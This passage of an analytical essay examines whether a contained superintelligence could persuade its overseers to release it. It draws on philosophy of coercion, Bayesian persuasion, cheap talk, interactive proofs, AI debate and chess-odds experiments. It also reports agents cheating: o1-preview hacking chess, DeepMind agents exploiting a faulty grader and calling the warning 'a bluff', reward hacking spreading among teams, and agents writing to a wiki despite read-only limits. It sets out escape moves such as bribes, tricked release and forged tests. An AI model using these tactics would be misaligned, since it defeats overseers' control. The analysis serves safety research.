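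Arguments that are too hard to follow cause a similar problem. El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument in technical language its audience can't understand is closer to manipulation masked as rational persuasion. By this standard, a superintelligence might have an excellent argument for its own release that it couldn't legitimately use, because no overseer could follow it. If it simplified the argument, the overseer would have to trust that the missing steps were sound. As the AI gets further ahead of its overseers, less of what it could truthfully say would count as rational persuasion.

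### Threats and offers

Coercion can work through force, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, or through threats that lead the person to perform the act themselves. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen, and imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip one beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person.

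The same puzzle would arise if an AI found a cure for a disease and would hand it over only in exchange for more freedom. The overseers would normally have no cure without the deal, so the AI is making an offer. But if the AI ought to share the cure anyway, it is threatening to withhold it. Nozick decides such cases by which course of events the recipient prefers. The overseers would surely prefer to get the cure with no conditions, so on his view they face a threat. Critics have objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

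Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce as well. David Zimmerman gives the example of an employer who offers badly paid work while preventing the worker from looking for a job elsewhere. Joel Feinberg went further. He thought an offer was coercive whenever refusing it would have unacceptable consequences, even if the person making the offer did not cause the situation. On his view, an AI could coerce people just by offering them help that no one else could give.

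### Binder's argument that persuasion is mostly deals

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get people to do something is to convince them that it's in their interest, and that this is easiest when it's true, because then there is real evidence to show them. Binder thinks most actual persuasion works this way rather than through trickery. If so, rational persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, so even this lower bound would probably be well above human level.

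A persuader who can offer only their own goods soon runs out of deals. Binder's solution is for the persuader to act like a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. The persuader learns what many people want, arranges trades among them and takes a cut.

Lyndon Johnson, for example, became Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post had almost no formal authority and its previous two holders had lost their Senate seats. He treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap their assignments for ones they valued more. Many of them disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he had got them their new assignments.

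Binder states as an opinion that most persuasion works through mutual benefit, and one politician's career can't show what the share is. The claim is plausible for everyday requests between colleagues or neighbours. It is less obviously true in the cases that worry guards, where a visitor wants something they have good reason to refuse.

If Binder is right, banning real inducements removes the most common means of persuasion. Yudkowsky's rules ban them, so a human player's failure under those rules is weak evidence that an AI with something to offer would also fail.

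A confined AI would still fall well short of Johnson, who knew every senator and had seats to distribute. It would talk to only a handful of people and could deliver only text. But Binder points out that an AI may often be able to solve people's problems directly, without arranging trades among others, and its makers built it to do so. Even in isolation, it could still offer those solutions, which are the most valuable things it has to trade.

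Each person may gain from their own deal with the AI and still prefer that it not become so powerful. Someone who refuses gives up their own gain and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. This reasoning hardly applies to a gatekeeper with sole power over the box, because their refusal keeps it shut. It applies much better where any one of twenty people can release the AI, because nineteen refusals achieve nothing if the twentieth person agrees. Oversight could then fail through rational persuasion, with nobody deceived and everyone judging their own interests correctly.

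### Seven moves under three sets of rules

The table judges seven moves by three standards. The strictest, "rational persuasion only", allows only true reasons that the overseer can inspect. The second is the AI-box protocol, Yudkowsky's rules for the role-play. The third is actual containment, where any move that frees the AI from oversight before the people responsible have finished checking it counts as a failure of oversight.

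| Move | Rational persuasion only | AI-box protocol | Actual containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True argument | Allowed, if not misleadingly selective | Allowed | Failure, even if every reason was true |
| Lie | Cheating | Allowed | Failure through a false belief |
| Promise or threat made in conversation | Threat: cheating. Promise: disputed, and cheating if insincere | Allowed inside the story | Failure if the overseer acts on it |
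| Real payment | Disputed | Cheating | Failure through a bribe |
| Tricked release | Cheating | Doesn't count as a win | Failure with no decision to release |
| Useful output that itself confers freedom | Cheating if the AI hides what the output does | Doesn't count as a win | Failure, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Action on the machine | Cheating | Doesn't count as a win | Failure that may involve no overseer |

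Whether payment meets the strictest standard is disputed. It gives the overseer a real reason to agree, which they can inspect and reject, and Binder would treat showing someone a good deal as rational. But payment changes the overseer's situation without giving them any information about the AI or whether releasing it is wise. A sincere promise of payment raises the same doubt.

The two sets of persuasion rules differ most on lying. Yudkowsky frees the AI player "from all ethical constraints that usually govern persuasive argument". Even if the player phones the gatekeeper outside the game to say that the AI is being honest, the call may be another tactic. A win under the protocol is therefore no evidence that an honest argument could have persuaded the gatekeeper.

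The protocol lets the AI player say, within the story, that the AI has rewritten its own code or changed how its thoughts appear to someone inspecting them. This can mislead the gatekeeper, but the AI player can win only through the gatekeeper's voluntary decision.

The role-play and reality differ most in the row on useful outputs. Yudkowsky's example of a limited internet connection now has a counterpart outside the game. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were working on a task that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found some 18,000 posts the agents had left on an obscure German wiki, where they asked each other for answers and pooled results. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. As far as the report shows, the agents didn't persuade anyone to give them permission to write.

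### What Suits's account of games explains

Calling any of these moves "cheating" assumes a game. The philosopher Bernard Suits, who gave the best-known account of what a game is, separates the goal from the rules on how to reach it. *The Elements of Sport* (Suits, 1973) describes the goal as a state of affairs that anyone could recognise without knowing the game, such as crossing a line before the other runners. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to reach it. A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first but hasn't won, because winning means reaching the goal by permitted means. A tricked release in the role-play doesn't count for the same reason.

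Suits also argues that players accept rules that make their goal harder to reach because the activity wouldn't exist without them. In his example, Smith is travelling from A to C to hear a concert when he learns that a rule forbids going through B. The rule seems pointless to him, so he asks another traveller, Jones, to sign a petition against it. Jones refuses because his aim is to get from A to C without going through B, and to do so before a rival does. He eventually realises that Smith must have been mistaken for a competitor in the race.

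A person playing the AI in the role-play is like Jones, and follows the ban on bribes because a release won by bribery wouldn't show whether persuasion alone is enough. An AI that only wants to get out is like Smith. It has no reason to rely on conversation if there is a quicker way out, and it never agreed to a contest.

The rules of a containment scheme have a purpose outside any game, since their makers believe that breaking them would be dangerous. But the danger is to people, and the AI may not care about that. Suits notes that outside games, people normally accept a prohibition because the forbidden method would have other consequences they want to avoid. An AI could have such reasons if it shared its makers' concerns, or if it expected to be caught and penalised. If it wants only the result, the penalty is its only reason to comply, and it has no reason to comply when it expects to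 escape detection.

The Marginalian (2026) summarises Suits's three kinds of false player: triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither. A boxed AI trying to get out looks like a cheat by that description, but a cheat has entered the game and usually depends on the others believing that everyone is still playing it. Nobody asked the AI whether it wanted to play, so overseers who call its escape cheating are describing a breach of their own rules, which the AI never accepted.

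In *The Rules of the Game*, Suits tells a comic story about what remains when nobody accepts any rules. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, take up sport and break every rule they can without detection or retribution. This works until a chess match in which Ivan makes an illegal move, Abdul puts Ivan's queen in his pocket, and they end up in a physical fight. Once neither man would accept a rule, each was limited only by what the other could physically prevent. Containment may be like this from both sides, because the overseers don't owe the AI a fair contest and can stop reading or switch it off in the middle of a sentence.

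### Do AI systems keep to the rules of a task?

AI systems now in use aren't quite in Smith's position, because their makers train them to follow instructions, which could reasonably be called a kind of acceptance. Researchers can test whether that acceptance holds when breaking a rule would get the result.

In an early and widely reported test, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research set language models to play against a strong chess program between January and February 2025, with hundreds of trials per model. According to *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat, successfully or not, in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated when the researchers prompted them to. Those models are long out of date, but a note that o1-preview wrote in a losing position is still instructive.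 It wrote that its job was to beat a strong opponent, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It had kept the goal of chess and dropped the rules, though one could argue that it broke no rule anyone gave it, since the instruction it quoted mentioned only winning.

Later researchers removed that excuse by stating what they expected. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes mathematics problems where the agent can access somebody else's claimed solution. One version explicitly asks for independent work, and another tells the agent that its abilities are being tested to inform a decision about deployment. Reading even the first few lines of the solution counts as cheating, but downloading the file without reading it doesn't. A failed attempt to read it counts in the first version but not in the second, so the same action can be cheating under one set of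 rules and innocent under another, as in the table of moves.

The clearest case of agents dividing over a stated rule is a Google DeepMind study that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published on 3 September 2026, as tbreak reported. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a shared set of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. They told each agent not to cheat and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the checks and give it no credit. In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems without cheating. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass off the other 34 as solved.

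Clark reports that 9% of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation and 5% did so after first holding back. Another 24% refused and reported the cheating or resisted it in some other way, and 62% never noticed that anything was wrong. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 didn't. All of them ran on the same model under the same prohibition, so differences in training can't explain the split. It probably depends a good deal on what each agent saw and when. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

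The agents that changed sides recorded their reasons. One had seen others get credit for false proofs and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", in a passage skybrian quotes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The warning was close to a bluff, because only the faulty grader enforced it. Competition also mattered, because each problem went permanently to whichever agent submitted first, so the supply was running out while honest agents worked.

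The agents that resisted had little effect. Some warned the others on the public message board, one announced a boycott, and several proposed repairs to the grader. They also sent complaints through a channel they believed reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run.

Larger experiments support the idea that enforcement matters more than the wording of a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to write programs and faced one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that had seen only honest work. When lone agents were told in a single sentence that code which passed the visible tests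 would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Vaid thinks the agents took acceptance as permission, and many of them cited it in their written reasoning. But a teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, which may be why most agents copied even a cheat that was marked as rejected in the record. In a separate test, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

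Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, kept to the rule in every case, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An AI system can therefore treat a rule as binding even when it would gain from breaking it and others have got away with doing so. It is uncertain how far this carries over to other settings, because the rule in these experiments concerned a programming test and an agent that broke it gained only a pass. Vaid also cites another group's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

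## What can be proved about the limits of persuasion?

Tests of present-day agents can't show what a superintelligence could do, but a few theorems from economics and computer science hold for a speaker of any intelligence. Each specifies a listener, a speaker and the rules between them, and proves that no speaker who follows the rules can succeed more than a certain fraction of the time. If such a limit applied to even one real overseer, the strong claim that a superintelligence could persuade anyone would be false. Whether it applies depends on how closely an overseer could resemble the listener in the theorem, and on whether anyone could make the AI follow the rules.

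### A listener who knows how the messages are made

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can influence another who is perfectly rational and knows what the first is trying to do. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the results in full.

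If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

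No investigation can raise the figure above 60. The judge is a Bayesian, someone who revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. A Bayesian can't expect to be more convinced tomorrow than they are today, because if they did, they should already be more convinced. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule that the belief after a message, averaged over all the messages that might arrive, equals the belief before it. For the judge, that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the belief they started with.

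Kamenica and Gentzkow had litigators, lobbyists and salespeople in mind. As an illustration only, suppose the listener is an overseer who at first assigns probability *p* to a boxed AI being safe, and will release it only if that probability reaches a higher threshold *t*. Let *R* be the chance that the conversation ends in release.

1. If the overseer releases the AI, their belief that it is safe is at least *t*. If they don't, their belief is at least zero.
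2. Their average belief at the end is therefore at least *R* × *t*.
3. That average has to equal *p*, so *R* × *t* can't exceed *p*, and *R* is at most *p*/*t*.

A similar step covers the case people worry about most. When the overseer releases an AI, the chance that it is unsafe is at most 1 − *t*. The chance that an AI is both unsafe and released is then at most (1 − *t*)*p*/*t*. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of AIs that are unsafe, gives the chance of release for an AI that is in fact unsafe. For an overseer who starts at *p* = 0.1, the limits are:

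| Threshold for release | Highest chance of release overall | Highest chance if the AI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

If 100 out of 1,000 AIs are safe, the best possible persuader would free all the safe ones and 100 of the 900 unsafe ones under the lower threshold. Under the higher threshold, it would still free all the safe ones, but only 11 unsafe ones.

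Neither the AI's intelligence nor the length of the conversation appears in these formulas. The calculation treats everything the AI writes as one long message, so the limit is the same for two years of conversation as for two hours. The last column also doesn't require that 10% of AIs are safe. Even if every AI were unsafe, an overseer who initially gave each AI a 0.1 probability of being safe and required 0.9 to release it would release at most 1.2% of them. A more trusting overseer who started at 0.5 with the same threshold might release up to 11%. If any one of twenty of the more cautious overseers could release the AI alone, the limit on an unsafe AI's chance of release would rise to about 25%.

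The bound also holds for an AI that lies as often as the listener expects, even though the prosecutor in the model has to report honestly. In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a question on LessWrong, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people think about persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the hard part is getting an AI to tell the truth, which the model takes for granted. He was right about the model, but Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that the sender can't gain more in any other kind of communication, including the kind where the sender can lie without penalty. A listener who knows how often the speaker lies allows for it, so the lies don't help the speaker.

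### What breaks the bound

For a superintelligence, the most doubtful assumption is that the overseer knows how likely safe and unsafe AIs are to send each message. Suppose the AI produces an impressive argument that it is safe. The overseer thinks that any safe AI could have written it but only one unsafe AI in a hundred could. Their belief that the AI is safe should then rise from 0.1 to about 0.92, and at a threshold of 0.9 they release it. But if every unsafe AI could have written the same argument, the overseer would release all of them instead of the 1% they had calculated. Their arithmetic is correct, but they underestimated what an unsafe AI can write, which is an easy mistake to make about something much cleverer than yourself. Yudkowsky's first two opponents underestimated the other player in much the same way.

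Faked evidence causes harm through the same mistake. An overseer who knows that unsafe AIs can forge a test result one time in nine will give the result less weight, and the bound still holds. The bound fails when forgeries are more common than the overseer believes, for instance because the AI has gained access to the equipment that runs the test.

An AI could also lower the threshold for release without changing the overseer's beliefs about its safety. Suppose that releasing a safe AI would do an amount of good *G*, and releasing an unsafe one an amount of harm *L*. Release looks worthwhile once the probability of safety reaches *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 0.9. If the AI offers a cure that makes the good nine times larger, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the limit on an unsafe AI's chance of release goes from 1.2% back up to 11%. If the cure instead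 makes the good 81 times larger, the threshold falls to 0.1, which is already the overseer's probability that the AI is safe, so they release it without any evidence of safety. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the sender cannot pay the receiver or change what the receiver stands to gain. That assumption excludes most persuasion if Binder is right that most persuasion consists of deals.

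Changing the overseer's values has the same effect. If the AI convinces them that imprisoning a thinking being is wrong, or that the harm would be smaller than they feared, the threshold drops even though they have learned nothing about whether this AI is safe.

Treating people as Bayesians is also a problem. A perfect Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, so an argument that only rearranges known facts can't change their mind. Such arguments often change real people's minds, and sometimes they should. Neyman pointed out that the model also needs a list of all the possible states of the world before anyone speaks, and thought such a list practically impossible in most cases. An overseer who has only considered whether the AI is safe has no ready answer when it points out that a less careful laboratory may be about to release a worse one. Charlie Steiner,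 who also answered Tadepalli, noted that an AI's moves might make the judge do something other than Bayesian updating.

### When talk is cheap

The prosecutor's report is worth reading because the law requires it to be honest. An AI, by contrast, can type "I am safe" without penalty whether or not it is true, and economists call such messages cheap talk. The classic analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studies a well-informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both.

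When the sender and receiver want even slightly different things, the receiver may no longer be able to trust exact reports. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example. The truth is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to choose the number that matches it, while the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because the sender wants 3/16, which is closer to 1/4 than to 0. The receiver can anticipate this and won't take exact reports at face value. Depending on how likely the four values are, the receiver may still believe a vaguer report, in which the sender reveals only whether the truth is in the lower or the upper half. Sobel and Crawford proved that communication in their model always has this form. The sender in effect names an interval that contains the truth, and the intervals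 can be finer when the two parties' interests are closer.

An AI that wants to be released whether or not it is safe shares no interest with its overseers on that question. If a message worked, an unsafe AI would send it too, so the overseer would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where cheap talk conveys no information. An overseer who starts with a 0.1 probability that the AI is safe, and needs 0.5 to release it, would therefore never do so. A persuader who could commit to a way of producing messages, as the prosecutor does, would get out up to 20% of the time.

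The AI's position improves if it has more than one thing to ask for. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the truth can become credible by degrading the information that serves its own interest. Wolitzky illustrates this with a seller who has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so it can say honestly which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an AI that would be equally happy with internet access or a larger computer might be believed about which is less dangerous, and so might get one of them. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such results are, because a seller with even a slight preference between the goods would be inclined to recommend the one it prefers.

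Real listeners are more trusting than the ones in these models. In the AI-box experiment, everything the AI player types is cheap talk, and some gatekeepers still released the AI, though perhaps from motives that the models leave out. An overseer could behave more like the listeners in the models by ignoring any claim the AI makes about itself that nobody can check. The overseer would still have to weigh the claims that somebody can at least partly check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and fully verifiable information as the two ends of a continuum.

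### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have shown that a weak checker can sometimes verify the claims of a speaker with unlimited computing power. In an interactive proof, the speaker, called the prover, makes a claim, and the checker uses coin tosses to choose questions to ask about it. The method must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can almost always convince the checker of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of convincing the checker of a false claim. Soundness would limit even a superintelligence's ability to persuade the checker.

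The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can turn one into the other by relabelling its dots. Six dots in a ring and six dots in two separate triangles have equal numbers of dots and lines, but no relabelling makes them match. With thousands of dots, the difference may be very hard to find. A prover can show that two graphs match by writing down the relabelling. Nobody knows of a short written proof that would always work for two graphs that don't match, so it is more surprising that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way to prove it by conversation:

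1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

If the graphs are different, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which one it has received. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about which graph the checker started from, so even the most intelligent prover can only guess, and is right half the time. A false claim therefore survives one round with probability 1/2 and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

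A prover who can see the coin, however, passes every time. It might use a camera or exploit a flaw in the program that generates the random numbers. The checker would see 20 correct answers in a row, exactly as if the claim were true, and would grow more confident with every round. Not every interactive proof depends on secrecy. In *Lecture 6*, notes from another MIT course, Rubinfeld and Bastani (2012) describe a method for the same problem in which the checker tosses the coins in the open. But a prover who could choose how the coins fall, or alter the checker's verdict, would defeat that method too. The theorem's guarantee holds only while somebody enforces the rules, so it offers no protection against these outside routes.

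### People as checkers

The checker in the original theory carries out every step perfectly, which people don't. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) put a human in that role, questioning a language model that has unlimited computing power. Each check the model passes counts as evidence for the claim. The human accepts the claim once there is enough evidence, or rejects it as soon as a check fails. If we know how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human makes a mistake, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions.

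Their example is a conference organiser who checks a long schedule for conflicts by comparing randomly chosen entries with fixed records. If one conflict lies hidden among 1,000 requirements, 100 random checks miss it nine times in ten. And if the organiser wrongly fails one check in a hundred, a perfect schedule gets through all 100 checks only about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also point out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The graph method avoids the problem of missing a rare error, because every round catches a false claim half the time. Questions that good are hard to find, and each use of the method needs its own. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with a second language model as the checker, so they didn't measure how reliable people would be.

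### Why a proof doesn't settle whether to release an AI

Rubinfeld and Bastani note that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Each of these problems has a definite answer, fixed by how the problem is stated. Zhang and colleagues likewise restrict their method to statements that are definitely true or false and that some procedure could in principle decide.

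Whether it is wise to release an AI depends on what it will do in situations nobody has described, how other people will react, and how much risk the benefits justify. An AI might be able to prove that a particular program never opens a network connection, though no general procedure can decide this for every program. Even with such a proof, someone would still have to judge whether the program's formal description matches the real machine, and whether a network connection is the right thing to worry about.

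Soundness also protects the checker only from false claims. An AI could still argue selectively by proving twenty theorems about its own code, all chosen to avoid the one component that makes it dangerous, and each theorem would pass every check.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue for opposing answers in short turns, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One AI might point out what the other has left out. The proposal relies on the paper's claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

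One of their examples is a debate between Alice and Bob about how many primes there are below a million. Suppose Alice gives a false total and says how many are in each half of the range. At least one of those two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. They called this an analogy and left it to experiments to show whether human judges can do anything similar. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to read the theorem as a promise about human judges, and argues that research on such methods should centre on learning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that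 training will produce debaters who play perfectly.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the way debates break a question into parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't show which without finding a factor, which could take longer than anyone has. An honest debater can therefore lose while knowing the right answer. This happened in experiments before anyone had a theory of it.

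In their solution, Bob only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice earns points by picking a claim where his estimate is off and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. If there are 100 ranges and neither of them knows where the factor is, Bob can give each claim a 1% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks, his estimate will probably be wrong by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing from the confusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this, on average over many questions, with computing power not much greater than Alice's. A version of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem.

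Bob can also spread small doubts over the steps of a correct argument, so Alice can rely only on arguments that survive a little uncertainty about each step. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, most of the sound ones still support the drug. An argument that fails if any one of its many steps fails is much more fragile, and this method may reject it even when it is correct. When deciding whether to release an AI, it is better to reject a correct argument than to accept a false one.

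These models all assume away the ability that Yudkowsky's argument is about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, so whatever the person answers to the last small question counts as correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) keeps the oracle, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses one whose answers can vary at random. In these models, a debater can influence which question reaches the judge, but not how the judge answers it. If a superintelligence could sway that answer, it could win the debate with a false claim. Debate might still make this harder by narrowing the question. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example of two AIs arguing over a large piece of software, the judge ends up checking only which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up, so talking them into a wrong answer should be much harder than talking them into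 opening the box.

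## Does enough intelligence overcome any handicap?

A debater gains little from being clever if the judge can settle the question by looking up a version number. Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case. A competent person can draw every game against any opponent, including a superintelligence, because the game has few positions and anyone can learn a safe reply to each. But this is true only if the opponent can do nothing except make legal moves. Those replies wouldn't help against an opponent who could bribe you, or who added a second cross while you looked away.

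Both sides in the dispute over boxed AI argue by analogy with games. Sceptics compare the AI to a strong player who starts with most of their pieces missing, and expect the handicap to outweigh the intelligence. Their opponents reply that weak players underestimate what a strong one can do with very little. Chess is a good test of these intuitions because programs now play far better than any human and can easily be made to start with fewer pieces.

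### Playing Stockfish with pieces missing

Chess players have long evened mismatched games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tried this against the program Stockfish 14. titotal was rated about 1,100, compared with about 2,200 for masters, 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen and an estimated 3,549 for Stockfish. Those ratings imply that titotal would win about one game in 1.3 million with all the pieces on the board.

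| Stockfish starts without | titotal's advantage in material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | 14% | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 18% | About 50% |
| The queen | 30% | About 90% |

The queen-odds figure comes from ten games, of which titotal lost one. The method was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual point values, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would make it 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and leave the program with fewer ways to set traps. At rook odds, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed roughly 30 more to win one. When Stockfish was missing only a knight, it won every time.

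A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, so the difference between 2% and 50% needs explaining. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and had lost most of the advantage by the time the extra rook could join in. Overseers who can cut the power to a machine may be in a similar position, because that ability doesn't help them if they think of using it only after the AI has achieved its goal.

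Advantages are also worth less to people who play badly. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster. He puts it at perhaps 600 for a good club player and about 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake. The developers who were asked to approve a dangerous command from a coding agent had a decisive advantage because they could refuse, but most of them approved the command.

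titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources at which a task becomes too hard, "no matter how high the intelligence". titotal admits that the games say very little about how large the imbalance would have to be against a real AI, because the world outside chess has secret information, many more possible strategies, and people who change sides. The standard of success is different too. A 90% win rate is comfortable in chess, but an overseer may not be able to afford a single loss.

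### Engines trained to play with fewer pieces

Stockfish isn't designed for such games. Ordinary chess programs look for the best move against an opponent who replies perfectly. A side without its queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so the program has little basis for preferring the moves most likely to confuse a human. It also rarely encounters such positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program whose neural networks learn chess by playing against themselves. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the program's regular networks played much worse as more pieces went missing. When the missing pieces were bishops, the network seemed to play as if they were still there.

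The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games, and trained the one for queen odds against a model of strong human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Until then, no grandmaster had lost an official match with an extra knight at that speed. The best result by a program had been Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* recounts three later matches, at different odds, against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world at fast chess. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* discusses a match at a slower speed against another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin.

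| Grandmaster | Leela starts without | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | A knight | Rapid (15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move) | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Nakamura | The queen | Bullet (a minute or two each) | Match drawn |
| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin | A knight | Classical (an hour or more each) | Benjamin won, fairly closely |

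Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference than it did. In December 2025, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reported that the program was beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games at rook odds, and that a human needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even in blitz with an extra queen. That same month the developers gave the queen-odds version a larger network, which added about fifty rating points in tests against other programs, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) invited the public to play against Leela when it started without its two knights. It also described an earlier challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight, with a $300 prize for the first strong titled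 player to come out ahead over 30 games.

With an extra queen, titotal beat Stockfish nine times out of ten, but could expect to lose about as often to a program trained for the handicap. On Lichess, where titotal played, the queen-odds version of Leela has been rated between about 2,000 and 2,900, depending on the speed of the game. titotal's rating there for slower games was 1,600. Even the lower end of Leela's range is about 400 points higher, which implies an expected score of about 9% for titotal. titotal partly anticipated this, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that a particular human would fall into.

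A handicap that is safe against one opponent may therefore be inadequate against another of similar general ability that has practised under it. Likewise, a containment scheme could give false confidence if it was tested on an AI that had never tried to persuade anyone through a text channel. Slower games seem to help the human. Benjamin won at the slowest speed, but this is only suggestive because he was a different player in a different match. If slower games do help, that supports making overseers wait before they act on anything the AI has asked for.

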